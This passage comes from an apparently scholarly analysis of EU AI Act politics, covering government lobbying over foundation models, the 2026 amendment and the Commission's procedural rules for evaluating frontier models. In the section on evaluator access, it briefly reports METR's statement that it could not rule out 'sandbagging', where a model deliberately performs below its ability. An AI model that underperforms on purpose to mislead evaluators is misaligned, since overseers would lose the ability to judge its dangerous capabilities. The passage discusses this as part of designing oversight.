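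Whether the late intervention succeeded depends on which earlier text the Act is compared with. Corporate Europe Observatory compares it with Parliament's position and sees a major victory for the companies, because most of Parliament's binding obligations, including checks on fundamental rights, disappeared. But the governments accepted far more than the Council's 2022 position, which left the substance to a later act. I put most weight on a comparison with the October outline, because it shows what was on the table weeks before the three governments intervened. The clearest loss from that outline is compulsory external vetting.

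The companies were content with the final Act, partly because their models fell below the threshold. Mensch called it "perfectly manageable for us", and Andrulis spoke of "significant improvements on the finish line". Corporate Europe Observatory noted in March 2024 that GPT-4 was the only model above the threshold. The interests that the governments had defended changed sooner than the law did. In February 2024 Microsoft announced a €15 million investment in Mistral, and *Mistral AI, Microsoft talks overlapped with lobbying EU AI Act* (Bertuzzi, 2024) reported that the two companies had been negotiating while Mistral lobbied for looser rules. By January 2025 well-funded German and British start-ups had faltered or stopped making major models, and Fortune's *Mistral’s secret powerbroker keeps Europe’s AI hopes alive* (2025) described Mistral as the only plausible European competitor left.

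### Germany's dispute after the deal

Germany's three governing parties still disagreed about the AI Act after the political agreement. According to Table.Media's *AI Act could fail in the Council* (2024), the Social Democrats and the Greens supported the compromise at the end of January, while the liberal FDP resisted it, mainly through Volker Wissing's digital ministry. The chancellor's office stepped in to settle the matter, and other governments waited to see what Germany would do.

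When the parties in a German government cannot agree, Germany usually abstains. With France and Italy also unhappy with the text, a German abstention could have made a blocking minority possible. Germany eventually agreed to the text, and all 27 ambassadors in Coreper approved it on 2 February 2024.

Wissing's ministry had much less bargaining power in January than in November. Negotiators had settled the text, and the ambassadors could accept it or lose it, so opposition at home came too late to win concessions, as Putnam's theory predicts. To change the rules on models, the FDP would have had to block the whole Act, including the parts that it and its partners wanted. After the deal, the German ministry responsible for applying the Act announced that it would work to keep bureaucracy low, a sign that it had turned to implementation.

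### Did the lobbying cause the reversal?

Political scientists use process tracing to study a single case like this one. They reconstruct the sequence of events and look for evidence at each step that one thing led to the next. Some evidence must exist if an explanation is true, but doesn't prove it. If Mistral changed French policy, its representatives must have reached French officials before the policy changed, and they did. Other evidence would be hard to explain if the explanation were false, such as a ministry document that credits a company's argument.

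Very little of that second kind is public. The closest example comes from Stanislas Polu, the founder of Dust, another French AI company. After a dinner with President Macron, he wrote that he had made a point one week and seen Macron make an announcement based on it the next. He did not say that his point concerned the clause on foundation models.

Aleph Alpha's lobbying papers and the German government both argued that the EU should regulate applications and leave models alone, but this similarity does not settle whether the company influenced the government either. Microsoft had told the Commission the same thing in March 2023, OpenAI had done so before ChatGPT, and the Commission itself had reasoned that way in its original 2021 proposal. Officials in Berlin could have found the idea there.

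Geopolitical competition is one rival explanation. *The European Union's Approach to Strategic Technology Governance* (Vanhoonacker, Christiansen and Lucenti, 2026) places the EU's AI rules in the context of renewed rivalry between great powers. On this account, France and Germany wanted to protect a European industry against American competitors and would have done so whoever lobbied them. Their paper opens with Europe's place in the "global race of AI". But this explanation does not easily account for their opposition to tiers. A tier that bound GPT-4 and spared Mistral would have favoured the European company, and Google was among those that wanted negotiators to reject tiers. Perhaps the governments expected Mistral to reach the threshold soon, feared that the Commission would lower it, or disliked the principle. Competition could also explain the push to pass the law, since Benifei cited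 the American executive order and the British safety summit as reasons to finish it quickly.

A second rival explanation is ordinary bargaining between the institutions. The Council had left the duties to a later act, Parliament had put them in the law, and the final Act states broad duties but leaves the details to a code. Negotiators might have reached this compromise without any lobbying by Mistral. Bargaining explains the general shape of the deal better than lobbying does, but it explains the timing of the November crisis less well, because the Council was still discussing tiers in October.

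The third explanation is domestic politics, and France's position is the hardest to explain without it. France proposed duties on developers when it held the Council Presidency in 2022, then led the opposition to them in 2023. Arda (2024), in *Taxonomy to Regulation*, expects governments to respond to the Act as pace-setters, foot-draggers or fence-sitters, in Boerzel's terms. France went from pace-setter to foot-dragger within eighteen months, though it had no national law on AI models whose costs could account for the change. The domestic change was the arrival of Mistral, a promising company with a former minister as its adviser. The FDP's resistance suggests that domestic politics mattered in Germany too. The public record on Italy is thin, and Mistral and Aleph Alpha do not explain why it signed.

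Ronit Justo-Hanani tested a similar set of explanations in *The politics of Artificial Intelligence regulation and governance reform in the European Union* (2022). She compared the EU's AI policy from 2017 onward with the predictions of theories about global economic competition, institutional structure and domestic actors' preferences. She concluded that all three drove the reform and that together they explain its different stages. That is plausible, but finding support for all three does little to rank them. Her study also came out before the fight over foundation models, so it cannot show which of the three moved governments in November 2023.

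Regine Paul's study of the Act's origins draws on policy documents and interviews with experts at the Commission and in its advisory group, according to the University of Bergen's *New article by Regine Paul explains drivers of EU’s landmark AI Act*. Similar interviews with the French, German and Italian officials who wrote the November paper would best help explain the later dispute.

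## The 2026 amendment of the AI Act

In 2023, France, Germany and Italy bargained over foundation models knowing that without a deal there might be no AI Act. When negotiators reopened the Act in 2026, failure to agree would leave a strict law in force, and more of it would apply from 2 August.

The rules due that August covered high-risk AI systems, and preparations were badly behind. According to the preamble to Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the amendment that lawmakers eventually passed, technical standards were late and governments were slow to set up supervision. The August date applied only to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as software that sorts job applications. The rules for AI inside products that EU safety law already covers, such as machines and medical devices, were due a year later. The hardest fight of 2026 was about products, so the August deadline did not directly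 affect the systems in dispute.

The Commission published its proposal, the Digital Omnibus on AI, on 19 November 2025. The table follows three provisions from that proposal to the final deal.

| Text | Start of the high-risk rules | Sexual deepfakes and child abuse material | AI in machinery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission proposal, 19 November 2025 | Once the Commission confirms that standards are ready | No ban | Under the AI Act |
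| Second Presidency text, 12 February 2026 | 2 December 2027 for listed uses, 2 August 2028 for products | No ban | Under the AI Act |
| Council position, 13 March 2026 | Same fixed dates | Ban | Under the AI Act |
| Parliament's position, 26 March 2026 | Same fixed dates | Ban | Looser rules for industrial AI |
| Deal of 7 May 2026 | Same fixed dates | Ban from 2 December 2026 | Under the Machinery Regulation |

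### Fixed dates for the high-risk rules

The Commission wanted the high-risk rules to start after it confirmed that the necessary standards and tools were available (SCL, *Council of the EU agrees position to streamline rules on AI*, 2026). The rules would have applied to listed uses six months after that decision and to products twelve months after it. Even without a decision, they would have applied to listed uses by 2 December 2027 and to products by 2 August 2028.

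Cyprus, which held the Council Presidency, had removed the condition by the time of its second compromise text and kept the two latest dates. The Council of the EU's *MS comments on the second Presidency compromise text* (2026) reproduces written comments from twenty-one governments. Denmark, Estonia, Germany, Ireland and Sweden wanted fixed dates so that companies could plan. Germany asked for a twelve-month delay for both groups, which would have applied the rules to the listed uses in August 2027, four months before the Presidency's date. Austria wanted the requirements to apply on schedule and only the penalties to be delayed, so that supervisors could give guidance in the meantime.

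Parliament chose the same dates as the Council. The law firm A&O Shearman (2026) listed them among the points where the institutions had converged before the April trilogue. A government or advocate who wanted a shorter delay therefore had until about mid-March to win the argument, because after that both mandates had the same dates.

Denmark's comments show how a small government can influence a text at the working stage. Its officials noticed that the draft also seemed to postpone the Commission's guidelines on which systems count as high-risk, which were due in February 2026 and already late. The final text exempts the article on those guidelines from the postponement. Others may have spotted the same mistake, but the correction closely matches Denmark's comment.

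### The ban on sexual deepfakes

The Commission had proposed no new prohibitions. Pressure for one came from a scandal over Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, in which millions of sexualised images of women and minors circulated without consent, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission confident of agreement between EU Council and European Parliament*. Spain proposed adding a ban to Article 5, the Act's list of prohibited practices, and called this demand a "red line" in its February comments.

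France drafted its own version. It argued that criminal law mostly applies after the harm is done, whereas a ban in the AI Act could keep such systems off the market. Ireland, Belgium and Slovenia supported the aim, but Ireland wanted careful drafting, Belgium was concerned about delay, and Slovenia was concerned about overlap with existing law. Finland was opposed because any new prohibition would complicate the talks and push adoption closer to August.

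MLex's *Common position on AI Act changes endorsed by EU countries* (2026) reports that the ban entered the Council's text in the same week that ambassadors approved the text, on 13 March. At the last minute, governments were still adding an exception to let police generate synthetic abuse material to infiltrate paedophile networks. Parliament also wanted a ban, and a source told Agence Europe before the April trilogue that the two positions were not far apart.

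The final wording differs from both national drafts. Spain's draft would have covered realistic fakes of people in "intimate, sexual or otherwise private contexts" where these were likely to cause significant harm. France's draft covered only systems designed to produce the material. Under the adopted text, a provider breaks the law if producing such material is the system's intended purpose, or if it is a foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider has no reasonable safeguards against it. The safeguards test covers general image generators, which a ban on systems "designed" for abuse might have missed. Users break the law only if they use a system to produce such material.

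Spain could not have blocked the text alone, so its red line probably mattered less than the support it found. The Grok scandal gave politicians a reason to care about a clause while they could still add it, much as ChatGPT had in 2023. The August deadline also helped. Because the amendment had to pass by the summer, a popular clause attached to it would reach a vote quickly, which was what worried Finland.

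### The machinery dispute

Annex I of the AI Act divides the products it covers into two lists, Section A and Section B. Manufacturers of Section A products must meet both the Act's high-risk requirements and the product's own safety law. Most of the Act does not apply directly to Section B products, such as aircraft, and the EU instead writes similar requirements into the product law. Manufacturers prefer Section B because they answer to one set of rules. According to Finland's comments, Orgalim, an association of European technology industries, had proposed moving all of Section A into Section B.

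Germany sent the Council a position paper on 23 October 2025, four weeks before the Commission's proposal, and further comments in January. In February it complained that the Presidency had ignored its request for a "lex specialis" rule, under which a company that met a product-law requirement would automatically meet the AI Act requirement with the same objective. Spain supported such a rule, provided the product law was at least as detailed. Neither the Council of the EU's *Second Presidency compromise text* (2026) nor the *Third Presidency compromise text* (2026), dated 5 March, would have amended the Machinery Regulation, the EU's safety law for machines.

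Friedrich Merz, Germany's Christian Democratic chancellor, then promised at the Hannover trade fair in April to free industrial AI from the "restrictive framework of AI regulation", according to Table.Media's *Industrial AI* (2026). On 23 April the same outlet reported that member states had rejected any weakening of the rules on industrial AI and that the Council was knowingly heading for open conflict with Parliament.

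Negotiators gave up on 28 April after twelve hours of talks, and an official of the Cypriot Presidency told reporters that agreement with Parliament had not been possible (The Next Web's *EU and Parliament fail to agree on AI Act changes* (2026)). Conventus Law (2026), a legal publisher, traces the breakdown to the checks for AI embedded in regulated products, not to the postponement. The centre-right in Parliament, backed by Germany, wanted machinery and medical devices to follow their own safety laws. Several governments and the centre-left refused, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #101*, which summarises reporting by POLITICO and Euractiv.

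Merz did not have the support of his coalition partner, the Social Democrats. The day before the trilogue, their group in the German parliament wrote to the party's members of the European Parliament under the heading "VERY URGENT!", asking them to oppose any weakening of the AI Act's common rules for all sectors. They argued that the changes would create inconsistent rules and gaps in protection, and would help foreign companies more than European ones.

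The negotiators met again and reached a deal on 7 May. Machinery moved from Section A to Section B, while medical devices and the other products stayed in Section A. The Commission must now add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation by delegated act. These requirements must reflect the AI Act's high-risk requirements, including those on quality management, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents, and must apply by 2 August 2028. Until machinery has its own AI standards, manufacturers can rely on the standards written for the AI Act.

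Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, describe the interval as a limbo. They imagine a forklift whose AI braking system fails to recognise a colleague and leaves no record of why. They argue that standards cannot create protections that the legislation does not guarantee. If the Commission keeps to schedule, there will be no gap, because AI in other products also comes under the rules only on 2 August 2028. If it is late with the requirements for machines, as it was with the high-risk guidelines, medical devices would have binding AI requirements from that day and machines would not.

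### How much Germany won

Germany's requests, most of them from its February comments, can be set beside the adopted text.

| What Germany asked for | What the amendment contains |
|---|---|
| Fixed dates for the high-risk rules | Fixed dates |
| A delay of twelve months for both groups | Twelve months for products, sixteen for the listed uses |
| Compliance with product law to count automatically as compliance with the AI Act | The Commission must specify the cases by delegated act by August 2027, and overall protection may not fall |
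| No duty to manage fundamental-rights risks that a system obviously does not affect | No such exemption |
| More time to name national supervisors, or a pause before infringement proceedings | No change to the deadline |
| Continued registration of systems that providers consider exempt from the high-risk rules | Registration continues, with fewer details |
| Product law instead of the AI Act for machinery and medical devices (April) | Machinery only, with similar AI requirements to follow |

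Germany did best on points that many governments wanted, such as the fixed dates, so its own contribution is hard to separate from theirs. The rule on equivalent product law resembles Germany's February request, but it adds something close to Spain's condition and has the Commission decide case by case. Machinery is the clearest German gain because the other governments had refused it two weeks earlier, though even there the German side changed which law contains the requirements more than how strict they are meant to be. The German government had hoped for more but decided to approve the result in Coreper, according to Table.Media's *AI Omnibus* (2026).

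The concession on machinery came through Parliament. Germany's October paper, January comments and February request had not changed the Council's position, whereas Merz's European party, the European People's Party, was the largest group in Parliament and held one of the two rapporteurships. His speech in Hannover cannot explain Parliament's position, which members had adopted weeks earlier, and Orgalim was pressing for the same thing without him. The chancellor may therefore have reinforced a demand that centre-right members would have made anyway. The Social Democrats also went to Parliament, so the two German governing parties fought out their disagreement through their European colleagues rather than through the German vote in the Council.

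### Models and the AI Office

The amendment did not change Articles 51 to 55, which define general-purpose AI models with systemic risk and set out the duties of developers of general-purpose models. The AI Office gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, as planned. The only change to this part of the Act concerns codes of practice. The Commission can no longer approve a code by implementing act. Instead, it assesses whether the code is adequate, taking account of the opinion of the AI Board, on which the member states sit, and publishes the result. According to the preamble, the reason for the change is that codes have limited legal effect.

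Frontier models did receive attention that spring. In the week of the failed trilogue, Parliament's internal market committee invited the American company Anthropic to a hearing on Mythos, a model it had held back because the model could exploit software vulnerabilities. But the Council and Parliament had settled their positions a month or more earlier, whereas the Grok scandal had broken in time to affect them. Advocates may also have seen little need for a new clause. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain argued that the Act already covered such cyber risks throughout a model's life, including during pre-training, the first main stage of training, and called for stronger institutions to apply it.

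Civil society had little formal access to the amendment process. In the spring, 35 organisations and researchers complained that the Commission had not yet set up the Advisory Forum, seven months after applications closed. They said debate on the amendment had been confined to "Reality Checks" with a small group drawn mostly from industry.

The amendment gave the AI Office more power over finished AI systems. It alone now supervises most systems built on a general-purpose model from the same company or corporate group, such as a chatbot that runs on its developer's own model. It also supervises AI that forms part of very large online platforms and search engines. National authorities still supervise AI in regulated products, critical infrastructure, policing, border control, the courts and some financial services. For the systems it supervises, the AI Office can inspect premises, make a company's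 commitments binding and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover. The new articles on these powers leave some procedural rules to later Commission acts.

A national authority that suspects a breach by one of these systems can ask the AI Office to act, and the AI Office must answer within four months. National governments thus gave up direct influence over some of the most widely used AI products but kept a right to be heard. The two institutions had still not agreed on the AI Office's powers before the April trilogue, though Agence Europe's source again thought they were close to agreement.

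### Late action and the August deadline

The bargaining model predicts that a lone government wins late changes only when a text has almost no votes to spare. This held inside the Council, where Germany's requests on products failed until Parliament backed them. Germany then won part of the change it wanted on machinery, although other governments had rejected it and no report suggests that Germany had a blocking minority. The model has only one voting body, so it leaves out Parliament's role. A government can gain influence late in the process if a party group in Parliament wants the same change, since no text passes without Parliament.

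This revision makes the prediction harder to refute, because analysts can find allies in Parliament after the fact for almost any late success. The revised prediction would be wrong if a government without such allies won a similar concession.

The prediction was that a deadline would shift the advantage to whoever could best do without a deal. In 2023 that favoured the opponents of model rules. In 2026 it should have favoured those content with the original Act, such as the centre-left in Parliament, and some of the outcome fits the prediction. Medical devices stayed under the AI Act, the Commission must reproduce the Act's protections for machinery, and Germany accepted less than it wanted.

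However, the governments that defended the common rules also made a concession within nine days of the failed trilogue. They too needed the postponement, because they were behind schedule with their own supervisory authorities. Machinery makers already had until August 2027 under the old law. The dates suggest that those demanding the change could therefore hold up a postponement that nearly everyone wanted, with little immediate harm to the industry they were defending. This inference leaves out German companies that use AI for purposes on the Annex III list, which would have faced the August 2026 deadline.

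After the deal, lawmakers had very little time before the old rules would have applied on 2 August. The Council of the EU's *Outcome of the European Parliament's first reading* (2026) records that Parliament adopted the negotiated text on 16 June without any of the fourteen further amendments that two right-wing groups had tabled. The Council adopted it on 29 June, and it was published on 24 July. EU laws normally enter into force twenty days after publication, which would have been 13 August. Lawmakers shortened the interval to three days, so the amendment took effect on 27 July.

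Raposo (2026), who thinks that the AI Act demands too much of high-risk systems, calls the changes more cosmetic than real in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* and says that they mainly gave Brussels more time. That is fair for the listed uses, whose requirements are largely the same but start sixteen months later. But it underrates the deepfake ban and the AI Office's wider powers, neither of which was a postponement. Whether it is fair for machinery depends on requirements that the Commission has yet to write.

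## Implementing and delegated acts after adoption

The AI Act leaves the Commission to write many details, including the requirements for machinery. Some directly affect frontier models, such as how officials examine a model and how much computing power indicates systemic risk. The Commission settles some of these by implementing act and others by delegated act, and governments and Parliament have less power over either than over a law. Much can depend on such acts. For example, the Council's Article 4b of 2022 would have left most of the substance on general-purpose AI to a single act.

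### How a committee of member states votes

The AI Act sets up a committee of member states and applies the examination procedure in Article 5 of Regulation 182/2011 (SpringLex, *Article 98 Committee procedure*). That regulation is the EU's general law on how governments supervise the Commission's implementing acts.

The Commission writes the draft, and one of its officials chairs the committee without a vote. Each member state sends a representative, usually from a ministry. Until the vote, any representative can suggest amendments, and the chair can revise the draft to win more support. The representatives then vote under the same qualified majority rule as the Council.

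- If a qualified majority votes for the draft, the Commission must adopt it.
- If a qualified majority votes against it, the Commission may not adopt it. It can return with a revised text or go to an appeal committee, where governments send more senior people.
- If neither side has a qualified majority, the committee has given no opinion, and the Commission may usually adopt the draft anyway. It may not do so at this point if at least 14 of the 27 states voted against, or if the act concerns people's health or safety. It can then go to the appeal committee, and if that gives no opinion either, the Commission may adopt the draft.

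A blocking minority has much less power over implementing acts than over laws in the Council. Germany, France, Italy and Malta could defeat a law that the other 23 states wanted. If they opposed an implementing act, they would only deny it a favourable opinion.

The example of the nine governments shows how much freedom this gives the drafter. With no rule in place, a proposed law had to stay below 80 to win six votes. If the Commission could adopt its text unless five of the nine opposed it, it could set the rule at 90, because only the four governments from 10 to 40 would prefer no rule.

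Committees rarely oppose the Commission. The Commission's annual reports on their work record more than a thousand opinions in most years, nearly all favourable. Committees split more often on politically sensitive subjects. In 2023 neither the ordinary committee nor the appeal committee reached a qualified majority on the weedkiller glyphosate, and the Commission renewed its approval for ten years.

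These figures do not show that committees are powerless, because the chair can change a draft before the vote and the Commission has little reason to put a text to a vote it expects to lose. The hardest cases may also never come to a vote, as Warntjen warns about laws.

Parliament has no vote on implementing acts. Parliament or the Council can tell the Commission that a draft goes beyond the powers the law gives it. The Commission must then review the draft and explain its decision, but it may keep the text.

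### Vetoes on delegated acts

For a delegated act, the Commission only consults national experts, who do not vote. After the Commission adopts the act, Parliament and the Council have three months to object, and either can extend this by another three. To object, Parliament needs a majority of all its members. The Council needs at least 72% of member states (20 of 27) representing at least 65% of the population, which is more than its usual qualified majority because it is not voting on a Commission proposal. Neither can amend the act, but either can revoke the Commission's power to adopt such acts.

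A minority of states large enough to block a law in the Council can also stop the Council from vetoing a delegated act. If Germany, France, Italy and Malta supported a delegated act that the other 23 states opposed, the Council could not veto it, because those 23 states represent only about 53% of the EU's population and a veto requires 65%.

Vetoes of delegated acts are rare, but they do happen. In 2019 the Commission adopted a delegated act on the technology that connected cars would use to communicate. Parliament let it pass in April, but the Council rejected it in July.

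The difference between implementing and delegated acts matters most for the threshold of 10^25 operations, which the Commission can change by delegated act. The Spanish Presidency's 2023 plan would have given governments a committee vote on each change. Under the adopted rules, blocking an increase or a decrease requires 20 member states with 65% of the EU population, or a majority of all members of Parliament.

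### The powers that touch frontier models

| Article of the AI Act | What the Commission can settle | How |
|---|---|---|
| 51 | The computing threshold, and benchmarks and indicators to supplement it | Delegated act |
| 52 | The criteria for designating a model as posing systemic risk | Delegated act |
| 53 | What the technical documentation of a model must contain | Delegated act |
| 56 | Whether a code of practice is adequate | Implementing act to approve it until July 2026; now an assessment without a committee vote |
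| 68 | How the scientific panel of independent experts works | Implementing act, adopted in March 2025 |
| 92 | How the Commission evaluates models and chooses outside experts | Implementing act, adopted in July 2026 |
| 101 | How the Commission conducts cases that may end in a fine | The same act |

The 2026 amendment thus removed governments' committee vote on codes of practice, and the AI Board's opinion does not bind the Commission. The 2024 Act also let the Commission adopt an implementing act with common rules for carrying out the model duties if developers and other participants produced no adequate code.

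Most of these powers are optional or have no deadline. The rules on evaluations and fines were more urgent, because the Commission could fine developers from 2 August 2026 and the Act required it to set out the procedure.

### The procedural regulation of July 2026

The Commission decided early to put the rules on evaluations and fines into one act, according to MLex's *Enforcement of AI models' rules in preparation by EU Commission*. It published a draft on 12 March 2026 and took comments until 9 April. It had planned to adopt the act by the end of June but adopted it on 20 July. The regulation entered into force on 10 August, according to Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, eight days after the enforcement powers began. The AI Office sent its first requests for information two weeks later.

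The final text, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adds no duties for developers, as a Norwegian government note in Europalov's *KI-forordningen* (2026) stresses. The Actuarial Association of Europe's *Response to the European Commission Consultation on the Draft Implementing Regulation* (2026) accepted that an implementing act leaves little room for substantive change. But the regulation determines how closely officials can examine a model, which affects how effective the existing duties are.

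PPC Land (2026) and Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules* describe the March draft article by article, and their accounts match the passages respondents quoted. Three responses show how much opinions differed. *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* (Uuk, 2026) sets out the requests of the Future of Life Institute, where Uuk heads European policy. CCIA Europe (2026) responded for an association of computer, communications and internet companies, and BSA (2026) responded for the software industry, including Microsoft and OpenAI.

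The table compares their main requests with the two texts. Model weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and whoever has them can run and modify the model. Logging here means recording what the Commission's evaluators do with the model.

| Subject | Draft of 12 March | Request | Final text of 20 July | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time for a provider's written observations | At least 14 days | CCIA Europe: at least four weeks, up to two months in complex cases | At least 21 days | Partly met |
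| Form of the defence | In writing, up to 50 pages | BSA: a right to an oral hearing | In writing, up to 50 pages | Refused |
| Experts' past contracts | With the provider, over 12 months | Uuk: from August 2028, exclude anyone with a conflict involving any provider in the past 12 months | With any provider, over at least 12 months, as a factor to consider | Partly met |
| Experts' interests | No declaration | Uuk: public declarations covering three years | A declaration of interest | Partly met |
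| Experts' later jobs | No limit | Uuk: no ties to providers for 12 months | No limit | Refused |
| Objecting to an expert | No formal right | CCIA Europe: a formal right | Providers may submit reasoned observations | Partly met |
| Access at the level of employees | Allowed | BSA: delete | Allowed | Refused |
| Weights and source code | Allowed | BSA: delete both | Allowed | Refused |
| Limit on access | No test of necessity | BSA: only what is necessary and proportionate | "Appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation" | Partly met |
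| Models without their safeguards | Not mentioned | Uuk: explicit access | Not mentioned, but no constraints that materially impede the evaluation | Partly met |
| Logging | The Commission may have it disabled and removed | CCIA Europe and BSA: delete this power | The Commission may have it disabled | Refused |
| Interim measures | Allowed before proceedings open | CCIA Europe: delete, or add a right to be heard | Unchanged | Refused |
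| Reach of interim measures | As above | Uuk: also during proceedings, and expressly for models already on the market | Unchanged | Refused |
| Sharing live data | The Commission decides how | CCIA Europe: delete, or consult the provider | The Commission may first invite the provider to propose methods | Partly met |
| Publicity and outside evidence | No provision | Uuk: publish summaries and let civil society submit evidence | No provision | Refused |

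The Commission met none of these fifteen requests in full. It partly met seven, four from the trade associations and three from the Future of Life Institute. These concessions mostly concern procedure and the choice of experts. The final text is close to the draft on the Commission's main powers over a model.

### Access, logging and the power to stop a release

The dispute over access was about what an evaluator needs to find a dangerous capability. Uuk argued that outsiders who can only send a model questions may miss one. He cited METR, an organisation that tests frontier models. In April 2025, METR said that its evaluation of OpenAI's o3 could not rule out "sandbagging", in which a model deliberately performs below its ability. BSA replied that officials could learn enough through controlled access with every query logged. It added that model weights are a prime target for thieves and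 foreign governments, and that anyone who obtained them could retrain the model for other purposes.

BSA's security argument is a good reason not to copy weights to an expert's computer, but a weaker reason to keep experts from examining them at all. The regulation allows both "internal access" and access to weights, so the Commission could ask for an inspection on the developer's premises. The Commission must also assess an expert's security arrangements before appointing one, but the regulation doesn't require it to choose the safer method of access.

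The final wording on employee-level access is, if anything, broader than the draft's. Access may now include, but "is not limited to", all the levels that a company grants its staff. AI & Partners, a Dutch business association, was already concerned that the draft would set a different standard for each company. According to PPC Land, the association proposed access "necessary and proportionate to the evaluation objectives". The final text adds a similar requirement that access be appropriate to those objectives, though "appropriate" is looser than "necessary". The Commission's decision can now also set minimum technical requirements, such as how quickly the model must respond to an evaluator's queries.

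Both sides had reasonable fears about logging. A developer that can watch the Commission's tests could learn what the Commission is looking for and adjust the model, but without logs it has no record of whether an outside expert took something. CCIA Europe pointed out that the Act itself requires developers of the most capable models to protect them against cyberattack. The Commission dropped the words "and remove", so a company would switch off its logging but not dismantle it. BSA had suggested that both sides agree on a logging protocol, which might have addressed both fears, but the regulation has no such rule.

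The interim measures are the strongest power in the regulation. If a model risks serious damage to health, safety or other public interests, the Commission can keep it off the market after only a preliminary finding that the developer broke the law. CCIA Europe argued that the AI Act and the EU's market surveillance law give such powers only over AI systems, not models, and that an implementing act cannot create them. If that is right, a developer subject to an interim order might successfully challenge the provision in the EU's courts. The Future of Life Institute benefited most from the refusal to delete the power, but it too failed to get it improved. Article 5(3) still mentions interim measures only before proceedings open, although investigating a complex model may take a long time.

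### How the test for experts changed

The rules on experts changed more than the provisions on access. Under the draft, the Commission had to check whether the expert and the provider shared ownership, staff or resources, or had had a contract with each other in the previous 12 months. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI developers see how EU Commission could access their models*, highlighted these criteria when the draft appeared.

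Uuk compared them with the rules of the European Medicines Agency, which bars experts who worked for the pharmaceutical industry in the past three years. Because few people can evaluate frontier models and many of them work for the developers, he proposed ignoring past ties until August 2028 and tightening the test afterwards. The Commission adopted neither the grace period nor the later exclusion, but it widened the check to contracts with any provider and changed "12 months" to "at least" 12 months. This is stricter than his proposal in the first two years and probably looser after that, since the Commission only has to take such contracts into account.

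It also added a declaration of interest, which Uuk had noted was missing. The form comes from the 2025 regulation on the scientific panel, which he had cited as a precedent. The Commission responded to CCIA Europe's worry that one expert might evaluate several competitors, and must now consider an expert's earlier evaluations on its behalf. Developers can submit reasoned observations about an expert, and the Commission may dismiss the expert if these meet the demanding standard of "manifestly and unequivocally" proving that the Act's criteria are not met.

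The article's rule on dismissal refers to observations under paragraph 4, but the right to submit them is in paragraph 5. Perhaps officials inserted a paragraph late and did not renumber the reference.

### Why matching text does not prove influence

The table doesn't show how much influence CCIA Europe had. Twenty-one days is halfway between the draft's 14 and CCIA Europe's 28, which looks like a concession, but officials may have started at 14 expecting to concede a week. Other respondents may have asked for the same thing, and so may governments in the committee, whose members could propose amendments until the vote. The preamble doesn't record what any government asked for. It says only that the measures are in accordance with the committee's opinion, which means that a qualified majority supported them.

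Shared precedents are another possible explanation. The Commission had already published a draft with almost the same title, *Commission Implementing Regulation on detailed arrangements for the conduct of certain proceedings* (2023), for the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. Officials working from an earlier procedural regulation could arrive at the same rules as respondents who cited it. CCIA Europe based its four weeks on competition law, which the Commission enforces. Even the declaration of interest, the closest match with Uuk's requests, comes from a regulation the Commission had written a year earlier.

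It is just as hard to tell whether advocates influenced text that did not change. The powers over logging and interim measures stayed in the text despite the companies' objections, and the Future of Life Institute had supported both. Its support may have helped officials defend the draft to sceptical governments. But the Commission wrote those powers and presumably wanted them, so they might have stayed without outside support.

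Successive drafts, the committee's minutes and the remaining consultation responses would help to settle this. If the 21 days appeared in a revised draft before CCIA Europe submitted its paper, the paper could not have caused the change. If an internal note credited the paper, the case for its influence would be much stronger. Without such records, the best-supported conclusion is that officials will adjust deadlines and safeguards during consultation but seldom give up a power.

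The comparison also leaves out any contact with officials before 12 March, as did Warntjen and Golub's data on the Council. The table would not show a company that persuaded the Commission in January to leave something out, or a safety organisation that persuaded it to include access to weights. Yackee's American interviews suggest that such early contact may matter a great deal. The consultation is therefore a poor measure of how much outsiders can achieve after a law is adopted, and their true influence could be greater or smaller.

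### Acts that the Commission chooses not to write

The Commission also decides which acts to prepare. MLex's *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* reports that the Commission's priorities for implementing the Act in 2026 were the procedural rules for general-purpose models, regulatory sandboxes (supervised environments for testing AI), and the AI Office's role in market surveillance. Updates to the thresholds and criteria for systemic risk were not among them.

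Even if the threshold stays at 10^25 operations, the set of models it covers changes. As developers train with more computing power, more of their models exceed it, including some that are no longer among the most capable. As they learn to get the same ability from less computing, a highly capable model can stay below it. The Commission can still designate such a model individually, but it has to justify each case, whereas a developer whose model exceeds the threshold must argue for an exception. The Act lists algorithmic improvements as a reason to update the threshold.

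There may be sound reasons for waiting. The AI Office needed procedural rules before it could use its main powers, so officials who had to choose could reasonably put those rules first. A new threshold chosen before they had evaluated many models would also soon go out of date.

No vote outside the Commission can override its decision to wait. The committee votes only on drafts that the Commission submits, and Parliament and the Council can veto a delegated act but can't write one. They could change the threshold by amending the Act, but that also requires a Commission proposal. This favours those who are content with the present rule, such as a company that wants the criteria left alone. A safety organisation that wants them updated has to persuade Commission officials to start work and then hope that neither Parliament nor the Council objects.

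### The next procedural act

On 12 October 2026 the Commission opened a consultation on a second procedural regulation, which implements Articles 75c and 75d. That summer's amendment added these articles to govern fines and rights of defence for the AI systems that the AI Office now supervises alone. A frontier developer that offers a chatbot based on its own model will be subject to both these articles and the July regulation.

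According to *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026), the draft has nine articles and covers who may see the evidence against a company, how the Commission protects business secrets, and how long it has to impose and collect a fine. As in the July regulation, the basic period is five years, certain steps in an investigation restart it, and it ends after ten years at the latest. The draft lists six such steps, up from four in the July regulation. Only outside advisers could see the full file, so a company's own staff would rely on documents with the confidential parts removed.

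The Future of Life Institute's *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* (2026) broadly supported the draft and asked for better protection for third parties who give the Commission information. In the spring, the institute had asked the Commission to keep complainants' identities confidential, because a company that builds on a developer's model might lose access to it after complaining. The July regulation contains no express rule on this. A second draft on a similar subject let the institute raise the problem again within a few months, which would be unusual for a law.

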